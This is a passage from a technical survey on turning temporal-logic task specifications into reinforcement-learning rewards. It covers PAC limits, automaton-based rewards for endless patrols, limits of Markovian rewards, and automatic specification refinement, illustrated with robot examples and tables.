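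For a failure rate of 10%, the agent needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, 161 if p = 0.01, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every p.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, combining five reward schemes with three standard learning methods. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the environments above and ran similar tests in a grid world. The algorithms needed more samples as the environment's probabilities became less favourable, as the theory predicts.

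### Which tasks escape

Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the whole class of safety tasks. Yang and colleagues show that an LTL formula allows a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula.

"Reach green within 100 steps" is finitary, but *eventually green* and *(not blue) until green* are not. Reaching green confirms the last task and touching blue refutes it, but an agent can stay on plain squares for any length of time without doing either. None of the seven tasks in the opening table of verdicts is finitary. If a task is co-safe, every success is confirmed after finitely many steps, but there is no fixed limit on how many.

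Discounted returns have a PAC guarantee because they depend almost entirely on a finite number of early steps. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the first 66 steps determine the return to within 0.01. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises the guarantee to any objective that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy from a long enough beginning of the run.

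The other ways around this problem require either more knowledge of the environment or a weaker guarantee. If an engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01, the two-environment argument no longer shows that an unlimited number of samples is needed, and algorithms with guarantees of this kind exist. Another algorithm returns the best policy it can find in a given time, along with a bound on how far from optimal it might be, but in the worst case that bound is 1, which is uninformative. An algorithm can also converge to the best policy with no deadline, and the 2024 work on average rewards shows that this is possible for every LTL task.

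These are worst-case results, and they don't imply that agents usually fail on unbounded tasks. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even in continuous environments, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. The results matter most for rare events. For example, 10,000 steps without a fall are not enough on their own to show that a robot will never fall.

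### Paying at a fixed horizon

A binary reward given only after a fixed horizon of H steps ranks policies by their probability of success. In the four-state example with ε = 0.05, the slow route succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95ᴴ⁻¹.

| Horizon | Quick route | Slow route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 15 steps | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 50 steps | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 100 steps | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The quick route is the right choice with a horizon of 10 steps, since the slow one would probably miss the deadline. The slow route is better once the horizon is 15 steps or longer. The deadline affects which route is better, as the discount factor did, but the designer has stated the deadline as part of the task.

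Discounting leaves this ranking unchanged but shrinks the returns. With γ = 0.9 and H = 50, they are about 0.0029 for the quick route and 0.0053 for the slow one. Returns this small may be awkward to learn from, and there is no reason to discount.

The timing of the reward matters if the designer uses discounting. Suppose the horizon is 50 steps but the agent receives its reward of 1 as soon as it reaches the goal. The quick route then has an expected return of 0.5 and the slow route about 0.31, as before, although the slow route now succeeds 92% of the time within the limit. Ending an episode as soon as success or failure is decided is convenient, but with discounting it favors the quick route again. To avoid this, the designer can either delay the reward until step H or set γ to 1.

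The agent may also need to know how much time is left, because a gamble that is unwise at the start can be the only way to succeed near the deadline. Yang and colleagues provide this information by adding the state of the formula's automaton to the agent's state. For a finitary formula, the automaton never returns to an earlier state before it accepts or rejects, so it tracks time as well as progress on the task. They then apply a known algorithm for fixed-horizon rewards, which needs a number of samples polynomial in the horizon and the number of combined states. Since the automaton can be very large, even a task with a guarantee may need far too many samples to be practical.

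## Patrolling for ever

Some tasks have no natural horizon. A security robot has to visit place A and place B again and again, and must never enter place C. In LTL, this is *always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C*.

No finite trace can confirm this formula, because even after 1,000 perfect rounds the robot could step onto C next. A reward based only on a final verdict is therefore never +1, and a robot that never moves gets the same reward as one that patrols perfectly.

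### Paying for each round

The alternative is to reward something that a successful robot keeps doing. A small automaton can track the patrol, assuming that A, B and C don't overlap:

| State | On A | On B | Elsewhere | On C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: heading for A | go to 2 | stay | stay | go to 3 |
| 2: heading for B | stay | go to 1 (accepting) | stay | go to 3 |
| 3: has touched C | stay | stay | stay | stay |

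On the trace "B, A, nothing, A, B", the automaton stays in state 1, moves to state 2, waits there for two steps, and makes an accepting step when the robot reaches B. The robot earns no reward for going back and forth over B, because it has to visit A between visits to B.

An automaton with Büchi acceptance accepts an infinite trace if it makes accepting steps infinitely often. Here that happens exactly when the robot keeps visiting both places and never touches C. The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting step and 0 for every other step, and the automaton's state is added to the robot's position as memory.

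*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) describes logically constrained reinforcement learning, a method that rewards the robot more often. The method can use several accepting sets, such as one for A and one for B, and it keeps a list of the sets that the robot still has to visit in the current round. When the robot visits a set on the list, it earns a reward and the method removes that set. Once the list is empty, the method refills it and a new round begins. With one set for A and one for B, the robot gets two rewards per round instead of one.

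### Tasks that need a guess

The patrol automaton is deterministic, but some endless tasks have no deterministic Büchi automaton. The standard example is *eventually always A* (go to A and stay there). A deterministic Büchi automaton for this task would have to make an accepting step during any long enough stay at A. The robot could then leave for one step, come back, wait for the next accepting step, and repeat this forever. The automaton would accept this trace even though the robot never stays at A for good.

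A limit-deterministic automaton solves this by allowing a guess. It has two parts, and the first has no accepting steps. At some point the automaton may jump to the second part without reading any input, and from then on it is deterministic. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) makes this jump an extra action for the agent. Jumping amounts to guessing that the agent will stay at A from now on, and if it later leaves A, the automaton enters a trap. The agent can learn when to jump through training, just as it learns where to move.

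Earlier methods used Rabin automata, which avoid guessing but have a more complicated acceptance condition. The condition is a list of pairs, each naming some steps that must recur for ever and others that must eventually stop. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show why this is a poor basis for rewards. In their example, a robot has to settle in either of two good cells and avoid a bad one. Its first move takes it to one of the good cells at random, so it can always succeed by staying there. But a reward based on one pair is given in only one of the good cells. If the robot lands in the other, it gets more reward by moving on and risking the bad cell. When the moves are equally likely to go either way, it succeeds only two thirds of the time.

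### Five quick rounds or an endless patrol

Büchi automata solve only part of the problem. Their acceptance condition requires only that accepting steps keep occurring for ever, but if the agent is rewarded for each accepting step, its total reward also depends on how soon and how often those steps occur.

In the first, a near loop takes four steps per round, but after five rounds a door jams and cuts the robot off from A. A far loop also takes four steps per round and never fails, but the robot needs 30 steps to get there. In the second, a cautious loop takes eight steps per round and never touches C. A shortcut takes four steps per round, but the robot has a 40% chance of touching C on its first leg. If the robot avoids C on that leg, the shortcut is safe from then on.

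| Route | Chance of success | Return with γ = 0.95 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near loop | 0 | 2.97 | 4.48 |
| Far loop | 1 | 0.99 | 18.2 |
| Shortcut | 0.6 | 2.77 | 14.8 |
| Cautious loop | 1 | 2.07 | 12.1 |

With γ = 0.95, the robot prefers five early rounds to a patrol that never stops. Raising γ above about 0.972 fixes this. But no value of γ fixes the second choice, because the shortcut earns rewards twice as often. Dropping the discount and maximising the average reward per step doesn't help either, since the shortcut averages 0.6/4 = 0.15 and the cautious loop averages 1/8 = 0.125. Hahn et al. and Voloshin et al. both give small examples of this fault.

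### Discounting visits instead of time

Hahn and colleagues remove the advantage of frequent visits by giving a reward at most once. At every accepting step, the run ends with probability 1 − ζ and receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it continues and receives nothing. A run with n accepting steps therefore receives 1 − ζⁿ on average, and a run with infinitely many receives 1. With ζ = 0.99, the expected reward is 0.049 for the near loop, 0.6 for the shortcut, and 1 for the far and cautious loops, which is now the right order for both choices.

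ζ must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. A failing policy gets some credit for the rounds it completes before it fails, and this credit must be smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. If the gap is 0.05 and robots complete up to five rounds on average before their eventual success or failure is certain, ζ = 0.99 is about the lowest safe value. If some policy succeeds with probability 1, any ζ works in theory.

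In practice, learning can fail when ζ is too low, as Hahn and colleagues found with a model of 41 states. The wrong route has accepting steps all along the way but ends where there are none. The right route has none until the end, where they recur for ever. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps at each value of ζ. At low values, the estimates for the two routes were equal, and the resulting mixed policy succeeded half the time. At higher values, the policy abruptly switched to the right route. The estimate for the wrong route reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

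Eventual discounting, from Voloshin and colleagues, gets a similar effect by applying the discount γ only when the agent visits an accepting state. Each visit earns a reward of 1 before discounting, so the first is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps separate them. After multiplication by 1 − γ, a run with n visits is worth 1 − γⁿ, the same as in Hahn and colleagues' scheme with ζ = γ.

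The paper bounds the error. Let m be the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in runs that fail. The policy with the highest return then has a success probability within

2m log(1/γ)

of the best possible. With m = 5, the bound is about ten percentage points for γ = 0.99 and one point for γ = 0.999. The guarantee needs m to be finite, which holds if there are finitely many states and actions. But m can still be enormous. A robot that touches C once in 10,000 rounds on average will eventually fail with probability 1, yet with γ = 0.99 its normalised return is about 0.99. Voloshin and colleagues concede that such a policy is hard to tell from a successful one, and they suspect that this is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment.

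Bozkurt and others published a scheme in 2020 that uses two discount factors, β in accepting states and γ everywhere else. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) restates and builds on it. Each accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β, and γ has to approach 1 much faster than β. In the limit, the return equals the satisfaction probability. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, the return is about 0.97 for the far loop and 0.05 for the near loop. The scheme is compatible with the theorem that no fixed discounted reward works in every environment because, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, the discount factor that is good enough for a particular environment depends on its transition probabilities.

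### Changing what the formula means

Another option is to change the task so that the distant future matters less. In GLTL, a variant of LTL that Littman and colleagues proposed, every temporal operator can expire at each step with a fixed probability. "Always not C" then means the robot avoids C until the "always" operator expires, and "eventually A" means it reaches A before the "eventually" operator expires.

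Suppose the robot has a 0.0001 chance of slipping onto C at each step. In LTL, it satisfies "always not C" with probability 0, because it will eventually slip. If the operator expires with probability 0.01 per step, that probability rises to about 0.99. Small errors in the estimated probabilities then cause only small errors in the result, so the task is much easier to learn.

In return, the designer has to choose expiry rates that suit the building. If A is 30 steps away, a robot that walks straight there arrives before "eventually A" expires with probability 0.74 if the expiry rate is 0.01, and 0.04 if it is 0.1. The patrol formula requires such trips repeatedly, so a rate that is low enough for one trip can be too high for a whole patrol.

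Discounted LTL also builds time into the meaning of the formula, but without random expiry. An event counts for less the later it happens, so a trace satisfies the formula to some degree instead of simply satisfying or violating it. Jothimurugan and colleagues cite a 2023 translation by Alur and others from this logic directly into discounted rewards. The translation requires all the operators to share one discount factor, and it preserves the best policy for the discounted formula, which may differ from the best policy for the original. In the four-state example, if a designer discounts "eventually reach the goal" heavily enough, the quick gamble becomes the best policy for the discounted formula.

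### Average reward without restarts

Most of these methods train in episodes, so someone has to return the robot to its starting point after each one. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) argue that episodes are a poor fit for a task with no end. They train the robot in one uninterrupted run and maximise its average reward per step. Instead of discounting future rewards, their learning algorithm subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward.

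Average reward favoured the shortcut in the patrol example, so the method needs two assumptions to rule such cases out. First, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes jammed doors and fatal accidents, although the latest version allows some states that the robot leaves for good under every policy. Second, the task must be an absolute liveness property, such as *always eventually A and always eventually B*, which means that nothing the robot does in a finite period can spoil it. Under both assumptions, the best success probability is either 0 or 1, so the robot never has to trade frequent visits against a risk of permanent failure.

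"Never enter C" doesn't qualify, because one step onto C violates it for ever. Putting "eventually" in front of the whole patrol formula gives a version that qualifies, but it lets the robot enter C any finite number of times before staying out for good. That may be acceptable if C is a wet floor, but not if it is a stairwell. The 2024 translation to average reward covers every LTL task, including this one, but its reward machine has to do more than reward accepting steps.

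The automaton can also break the first assumption even when the building satisfies it. If the robot jumps too early on *eventually always A* and then leaves A, it can walk back, but the automaton remains in its trap. Kazemi and colleagues construct a reward machine that avoids such dead ends. In their experiments, the method reliably converged to optimal policies in the continuing setting, including cases where dead ends had made earlier methods fail. They also show how to add a second objective, so that the robot can learn, for example, which of the policies that satisfy the patrol task uses the least energy per step.

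### The patrol on a grid

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested this patrol on a 5 × 5 grid with four actions. Their automaton has three states, so the robot has 25 × 3 = 75 combinations of position and automaton state to learn. The Rabin automaton in an earlier study of the same task has six states, which makes 150 combinations.

They used Q-learning with a discount of 0.95, applied only at rewarded steps, much as in eventual discounting. Over ten trials, the learned estimate of the success probability averaged 0.994, while a model checker given a complete model of the grid computed the true maximum as 1. Learning took 500 episodes and about six seconds on an ordinary computer, compared with 1,000 episodes when they used a Rabin automaton.

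In a continuous version of the patrol, a cart balancing a pole had to keep moving between a yellow and a green region without dropping the pole or entering the unsafe parts of the track. Training converged after 100 episodes, compared with 420 for the Rabin automaton. The paper gives no success probability for this task, because no exact method can calculate the true maximum in a continuous environment.

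The results were worse on some slippery grids where the robot had to visit four regions in order and avoid unsafe ones. On one with 400 cells, the estimate averaged 0.735 with a standard error of 0.235, although the true maximum was 0.972. The difficulty came from how much the robot had to do correctly before it received any reward, not from endless repetition, since these tasks end after the fourth region.

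### Learning through a differentiable simulator

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin address sparse rewards with a simulator that can calculate how a small change in an action would change everything that follows. Ordinary algorithms have to discover this by trying many actions. But a small change in an action usually doesn't change whether a formula is satisfied, so there is no slope to follow.

The paper's example is a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at a constant rate and has to stop in a parking area without driving onto the grass. It succeeds only if its deceleration is between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared. The paper smooths the sudden changes between success and failure with soft labels, which give a proposition such as "the car is in the parking area" a probability that rises gradually across the boundary. The automaton's state becomes a list of probabilities, and the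 reward is proportional to the probability of being in an accepting state.

The experiments used four simulated robots: a pole on a cart, and robots with one, two and four legs. The cart had to stay below a speed limit and repeatedly return to the central region. It also had to bring the tip of the pole to one height and then another. The two algorithms that used the simulator's gradients both reached a return above 0.8 within 20 million steps, where 1 would mean certain success. Of the two standard algorithms, one learned nothing useful in any of its five runs of 100 million steps, and the other failed in one run. The gap was similar for the two-legged robot.

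When the experimenters reduced each task to a single condition, such as reaching a certain speed, all four algorithms learned it almost perfectly. This suggests that the gradients matter most when the formula is complicated. The standard algorithms did no better with soft labels alone than with ordinary labels.

The returns are only a stand-in for success rates, because the experimenters calculated them with the soft labels. With the paper's basic formula and distances in metres, a car 10 centimetres inside the parking area counts as parked with a probability of only 0.52. The method also needs a simulator with accurate gradients, which a designer may not have for a robot in a real building.

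### Does a patrol ever need to be endless?

Real patrols, however, end when the battery runs down or the shift is over. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that a finite horizon is often sufficient in practice, and Voloshin and colleagues suggest requiring good behaviour for "a long, but finite amount of time".

The reply is strong, because nobody can measure the success rate of an endless patrol by watching it. Voloshin and colleagues could show that their agent moved between the red and yellow zones and avoided the blue one, but they describe calculating its satisfaction probability in a continuous environment as an open problem. If the patrol is a shift of 1,000 steps, an experimenter can run the robot 500 times and count the successes. The success rate over a shift is also what the robot's owner wants to know. A robot that touches C once in 10,000 rounds is certain to fail the endless task,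 but it completes a shift of 100 rounds safely 99% of the time.

The designer can't just add a time limit to the original formula, because on a finite trace that formula would require the robot to be at both A and B at the last step, which is impossible. They have to write a new task instead, such as "complete 100 rounds in 1,000 steps without touching C". The cautious loop completes 125 rounds in that time, so it always succeeds, while the shortcut still succeeds only 60% of the time. If the designer asks for 150 rounds, the cautious loop always fails and the shortcut becomes the better choice. These numbers affect the robot's behaviour as much as a discount factor would, but they are in the specification, where the owner can read and dispute them.

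The finite task is also harder to represent. To count 100 rounds, the automaton needs about 200 states instead of three, and the robot may need a clock as well. The only exact reward comes at the end of the shift, and an untrained robot will almost never complete the 100 rounds needed to earn it. A designer can therefore train the robot on the endless patrol, which has a small automaton and a reward in every round, and then test it on the finite task.

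## Tasks that no success-or-failure verdict captures

Every task so far has had a formula, and the difficulty was to find a reward that matched it. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume that a suitable reward exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, stated in 2004, is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. The hypothesis does not specify what counts as a goal or whether the reward may depend on the past, and whether it is true depends on both.

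### Two rooms and two corridors

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who specifies a set of acceptable policies. They ask whether some Markovian reward gives every policy in the set the highest return and every other policy a lower one.

Their smallest counterexample has two states, a west room and an east room, and two actions, taking the north or the south corridor between them. The robot starts in the west room, and each move takes it to the other room. The designer wants it to go round in a loop, in either direction, so it has to leave the two rooms by different corridors. A shorter article with the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), uses a larger version in which a robot circles an obstacle on a grid.

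Let w(N) and w(S) be the rewards for leaving the west room by the north and south corridors, and e(N) and e(S) the same for the east room. A policy based only on the current room has four options:

| Leaves west by | Leaves east by | Acceptable | Return, times (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| north | south | yes | w(N) + γe(S) |
| south | north | yes | w(S) + γe(N) |
| north | north | no | w(N) + γe(N) |
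| south | south | no | w(S) + γe(S) |

Whatever the four rewards are, the returns of the two loops add up to the same total as the returns of the two policies that shuttle along one corridor. The loops therefore cannot both have higher returns than both shuttling policies. If the loops tie for the highest return, all four policies tie.

Memory solves this problem, as it did for the there-and-back errand. A reward machine can record which corridor the robot used last and give a reward of 1 whenever it takes the other one. LTL can also express the task, as *always (north implies next south, and south implies next north)*. So the example refutes the hypothesis only if the reward must be Markovian in the original state.

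Memory does not help with the paper's other counterexample, in which the designer cares what the robot would do in a place it never reaches. Two policies that differ only there produce the same trace, so no reward can distinguish them. The designer might have a good reason to care, for instance if someone could later carry the robot there, but then the model of the environment should include that possibility.

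Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably stranger than what designers usually want, so these shares are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice.

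### Serving two wards fairly

Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test that requires the reward to rank all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect ones correctly. They examine three classes of task, starting with those that have several objectives.

Suppose a hospital robot delivers supplies to two wards, and its owner judges it by the ward it serves worse.

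| Policy | Daily deliveries to A | Daily deliveries to B | Worse-served ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve only B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Go back and forth | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markovian reward gives the right ranking, a weighted sum of the separate rewards gives it too. Ignoring discounting, let a delivery to A earn w and a delivery to B earn 1 − w. The first two policies then earn 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The third earns 4, so no weights rank it first. The theorem also implies that, except in degenerate cases, no Markovian reward can express two other common rules: putting safety strictly first and using speed only to break ties, and maximising speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

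These rules compare averages over many runs. A robot that tosses a coin each morning and serves one ward all day averages five deliveries to each ward, so it ranks above the one that goes back and forth. An owner who wants fairness every day has a different requirement, which a reward machine can approximate by rewarding each completed round of A and B, as in the patrol. But if the requirement is about the average, a verdict on a single day can't establish whether the robot meets it.

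### Avoiding a gamble

A robot at a fork can take one aisle and deliver 5 parcels for certain, or take the other and deliver 11 half the time and none otherwise. The second aisle has the higher average, 5.5 parcels, but a cautious owner may prefer the certain 5.

Economists model such caution with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. The safe aisle then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the gamble averages √11/2 ≈ 1.66. But if the robot has already delivered 100 parcels, the gamble is slightly better, averaging (√111 + √100)/2 ≈ 10.27 against √105 ≈ 10.25 for the safe aisle. The right choice at the fork therefore depends on what happened earlier, which a Markovian reward does not account for.

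Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one's return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other's. A designer therefore cannot make a reward risk-averse by finding a second one whose return is the square root or logarithm of the first's return. Some environments are exceptions, such as those where the robot's position reveals its whole past, but the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward would fail elsewhere.

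Memory helps here too, because the designer can reward each delivery with √(new total) − √(old total), and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. A finite reward machine can do this up to some maximum number of parcels. The verdict "deliver at least five parcels" makes the robot choose the safe aisle from the start, but it treats delivering five parcels and delivering 11 as equally good.

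### Still able to go back

The third class is modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does happen. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always stay able to return to the start.

Suppose a robot must always be able to leave any room it enters, and it goes into a side room and works there for the rest of its shift. It has followed the instruction if the door stays open and broken it if the door locks behind it. Both runs produce the same trace, "start, door, room, room, …", so any method that uses only the trace must give them the same verdict. Neither LTL, which describes only what actually occurs, nor a reward machine, however much memory it has, can express this instruction.

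*Always eventually start* requires the robot to keep going back to the start, while the instruction only requires that it always be able to. Computation tree logic describes the possible branches of the future, so it can directly express the requirement that at every moment on every path, some continuation leads back to the start.

A designer who knows the building can still get around the problem by adding the proposition "the start is reachable from here" and requiring it always to hold. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does. But no single reward works in all environments unless the task depends on the environment only trivially. For the return task, someone would have to work out which squares allow a return, which Skalse and Abate argue defeats the purpose of learning in an unknown environment.

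Such tasks are useful when a simulator is imperfect. A robot trained only to stay out of danger may pass right next to it, whereas one trained to avoid squares from which it could quickly get into danger has some protection if the simulator understates the risk.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Other formalisms can express some of these tasks, but none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Researchers have compared 17 formalisms, counting one as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For some pairs, each formalism can produce rankings that the other cannot, so the 17 cannot all be ordered from least to most expressive.

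Markovian rewards are among the least expressive ways to specify a task. Reward machines can express everything that Markovian rewards can, and more. A rule that assigns an arbitrary number to each complete run can express anything that Markovian rewards, reward machines, LTL or average reward can. But such a rule cannot express "succeed at least half the time, and beyond that it doesn't matter", because that requirement applies to the policy as a whole. Formalisms that score or rank whole policies are more expressive still.

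Reward machines and LTL are incomparable, as two small examples show:

- **LTL can express it, reward machines cannot.** A robot on a plain square steps onto green with probability α at each step and otherwise waits. It satisfies *eventually green* with probability 1 for every α above 0, and with probability 0 if α = 0. LTL therefore ranks all positive values of α equally, and above 0. The discounted return from a reward machine changes gradually with α, so if all positive values tie, α = 0 must tie with them.
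- **Reward machines can express it, LTL cannot.** A robot always takes the first, second or third of three corridors, and the owner prefers them in that order. A reward machine can pay 1, 0 and −1. If nothing is random, each policy either satisfies a formula or does not, so LTL can sort the three policies into only two groups.

The comparison covers policies that use only the current state, and it does not account for how hard each objective is to optimise. Some of its equivalences also rely on encoding an entire infinite run in the digits of one number, which no real computer could do.

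### When preferences do reduce to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from the designer's preferences and ask what they must be like for a reward to exist. The preferences are between outcomes, where an outcome is a probability distribution over finite histories. A Markovian reward represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exactly when five conditions hold:

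1. **Completeness.** The designer prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** The preferences contain no cycles.
3. **Independence.** If A is better than B, it remains better when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

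The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They already guarantee a reward of some kind, since the designer can pay the change in utility that each step brings, but this payment may depend on the whole history. The fifth removes that dependence. It gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where u is utility, t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. A first step can shrink the difference between two futures, but it cannot reverse which is better. In the two-corridor task it does reverse it: after going out by the north corridor, the robot should come back by the south one, and vice versa. Adding the last corridor to the state fixes this.

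A binary reward at a fixed horizon satisfies the first four conditions because each trace has a utility of 1 or 0. Adding the remaining formula to the state satisfies the fifth.

Limits on averages can violate independence. Suppose a robot can take a fast route, which takes five minutes and uses 12 units of battery, or a slow one, which takes ten minutes and uses six units. Its owner wants the quickest service that uses at most ten units on average. The owner prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast one exceeds the limit. But if each option is mixed equally with the slow route, the preference reverses. Mixing the fast and slow routes averages 7.5 minutes and nine units, which is within the limit and quicker than always taking the slow route. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with two reward functions.

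Continuity fails if the owner insists that no amount of time saved could justify any added risk of hitting someone. Completeness fails if the owner cannot compare two goods. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasises that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable.

A defender of the hypothesis can argue that preferences that break these conditions are irrational. This argument is convincing for cyclic preferences, and fairly convincing for the owner who tolerates no added risk, since a robot that strictly followed that rule might never leave its charger. It is much less convincing for a limit on average battery use, which is an ordinary engineering requirement.

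### Approximation and learning

Another possible reply is that an approximate reward is often good enough, and Abel and colleagues' results give this some support. A looser version of their test lets acceptable policies have different returns as long as they all beat the unacceptable ones. In the two-corridor task, a designer might want only to rule out using the south corridor in both directions. If the other three policies must have equal returns, the forbidden policy has the same return too. Under the looser test, a reward of 1 for each use of the north corridor is enough. The loop task still fails, because the returns in its table still add up to the same totals. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose in the worst case when a single reward approximates several objectives.

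Agents can learn some tasks that no Markovian reward expresses. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that pursue objectives in strict order of priority, maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, avoid risk, or handle certain modal tasks. Conversely, LTL easily expresses *eventually green*, but no fixed number of samples is enough to learn that task in every environment.

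## A trap inside a room and detectors that err

In most of the examples so far, the agent always had correct information about which square was green, and "green" meant exactly what the designer intended. In a real building, a designer draws and names regions on a map, and the robot uses sensors to determine which region it is in. Either step can go wrong even when the formula is correct.

### The trap in the middle region

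*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) gives the example of a robot in a building with nine rooms. The robot has to reach a middle region, MID, and then GOAL, which is written in SPECTRL as *achieve MID; achieve GOAL*. MID contains a trap that the robot can enter but never leave. The specification still looks sensible because a path leads from MID to GOAL.

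The verdict on a complete run is still correct, because a robot stuck in the trap never reaches GOAL and so fails. With one binary reward for the whole task, an agent could learn to avoid the trap. Training each leg separately, as DiRL does, causes a problem because a robot in the trap has completed the first leg.

Suppose the first policy reaches MID in 95% of runs, but 40% of those arrivals are in the trap. Even a perfect policy for the second leg then succeeds in only 60% of the runs that reach MID, so the robot completes the whole task in 57% of runs. More training on the second leg cannot raise these rates, because the robot enters the trap on the first leg.

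Ambadkar and colleagues call such a specification coarse: it is logically correct but too loose to guide the learner. Their program, AutoSpec, works alongside a learning algorithm such as DiRL. It estimates how often each leg succeeds and looks for legs below a threshold that the user sets. For each of these it samples some runs and tries four changes in order, stopping at the first that lifts the leg above the threshold:

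1. It shrinks the target to the part that successful runs reached, and adds the places where runs failed to the forbidden area. It outlines both with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It shrinks the region where the leg begins. A straight cut separates the starting points that led to success from those that led to failure, and AutoSpec keeps the successful side.
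4. It adds a detour through another region that the specification already names.

The third change applies to the trap in MID. Runs that start in the trap fail, so AutoSpec removes the trap from MID. Since MID is also the target of the first leg, the first policy now has to reach the safe part of MID.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec cannot raise the success rate by counting failures as successes. It also cannot repair a region that the designer drew too small, because enlarging the region would accept runs that the original rejects. AutoSpec does not always find a useful refinement, and the researchers argue that no algorithm could guarantee one in general continuous environments, where even checking whether a policy reaches a region with a given probability is undecidable. Its shapes are also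 crude, since one straight cut cannot separate a trap in the centre of a room from the floor around it, and a convex hull around safe points on all sides of the trap would include the trap.

In four experiments, each with a different fault, success rates rose as follows:

| Fault | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | smaller target | 15% | 85% |
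| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | larger forbidden area | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | smaller starting region | 40% | 80% |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others. A robot can learn to avoid the bad part of MID, but it cannot choose where the whole task begins. If the test also leaves out the hopeless starting points, the success rate rises even when the robot performs no better from the remaining ones.

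In a building of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0 to about 60%. In randomly generated 100-room buildings, DiRL alone stayed at about 20% and AutoSpec again reached about 60%, although the appendix to the paper's 2025 version gives a plateau of about 50%. In four of the five random buildings, the main obstacle was a single leg of the route, leading out of a central region. Refinement raised the success rate on that leg from 10–15% to 50–70%, which still limits success on the whole route. Training took only about 390 seconds in total, compared with 240 for DiRL alone.

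AutoSpec failed when Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with LSTS, the dynamic task sampling method designed to minimise exploration. LSTS spread training over all the legs and never completed the later ones, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from.

### One name for several viewpoints

A region can also suit one job and not another. A robot that inspects pipes may read a meter from across the room on a routine check, but has to come close to it in an emergency. There are far too many viewpoints for the designer to write a separate proposition for each.

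Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning of Flexible Policies for Symbolic Instructions with Adjustable Mapping Specifications*, keep one proposition, "read the meter", and give the policy extra numbers, such as the required distance and angle. The labelling function uses the same numbers, so the designer can change what counts as reading the meter without retraining the robot. In simulation, the method succeeded in 96% of navigation episodes with up to four symbols per task, 90% with up to six, and in 80% of episodes with a robot arm that inspects pipes. These rates fell to 2%, 8% and 20% when training included long tasks from the beginning instead of starting with short ones.

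Hatanaka and colleagues assume that the labels are exact. In the navigation task, the robot counts as seeing a letter on the wall if it stands in the right circle and faces within 20 degrees of the right direction, so no program has to recognise the letter in the camera image.

### What one error in a thousand steps costs

Suppose that at each step the agent spends away from green, a detector falsely reports green with probability f, independently of the other steps. Over H such steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − (1 − f)ᴴ. The table sets H to the time limits of LetterWorld (75 steps) and ZoneEnv (1,000 steps).

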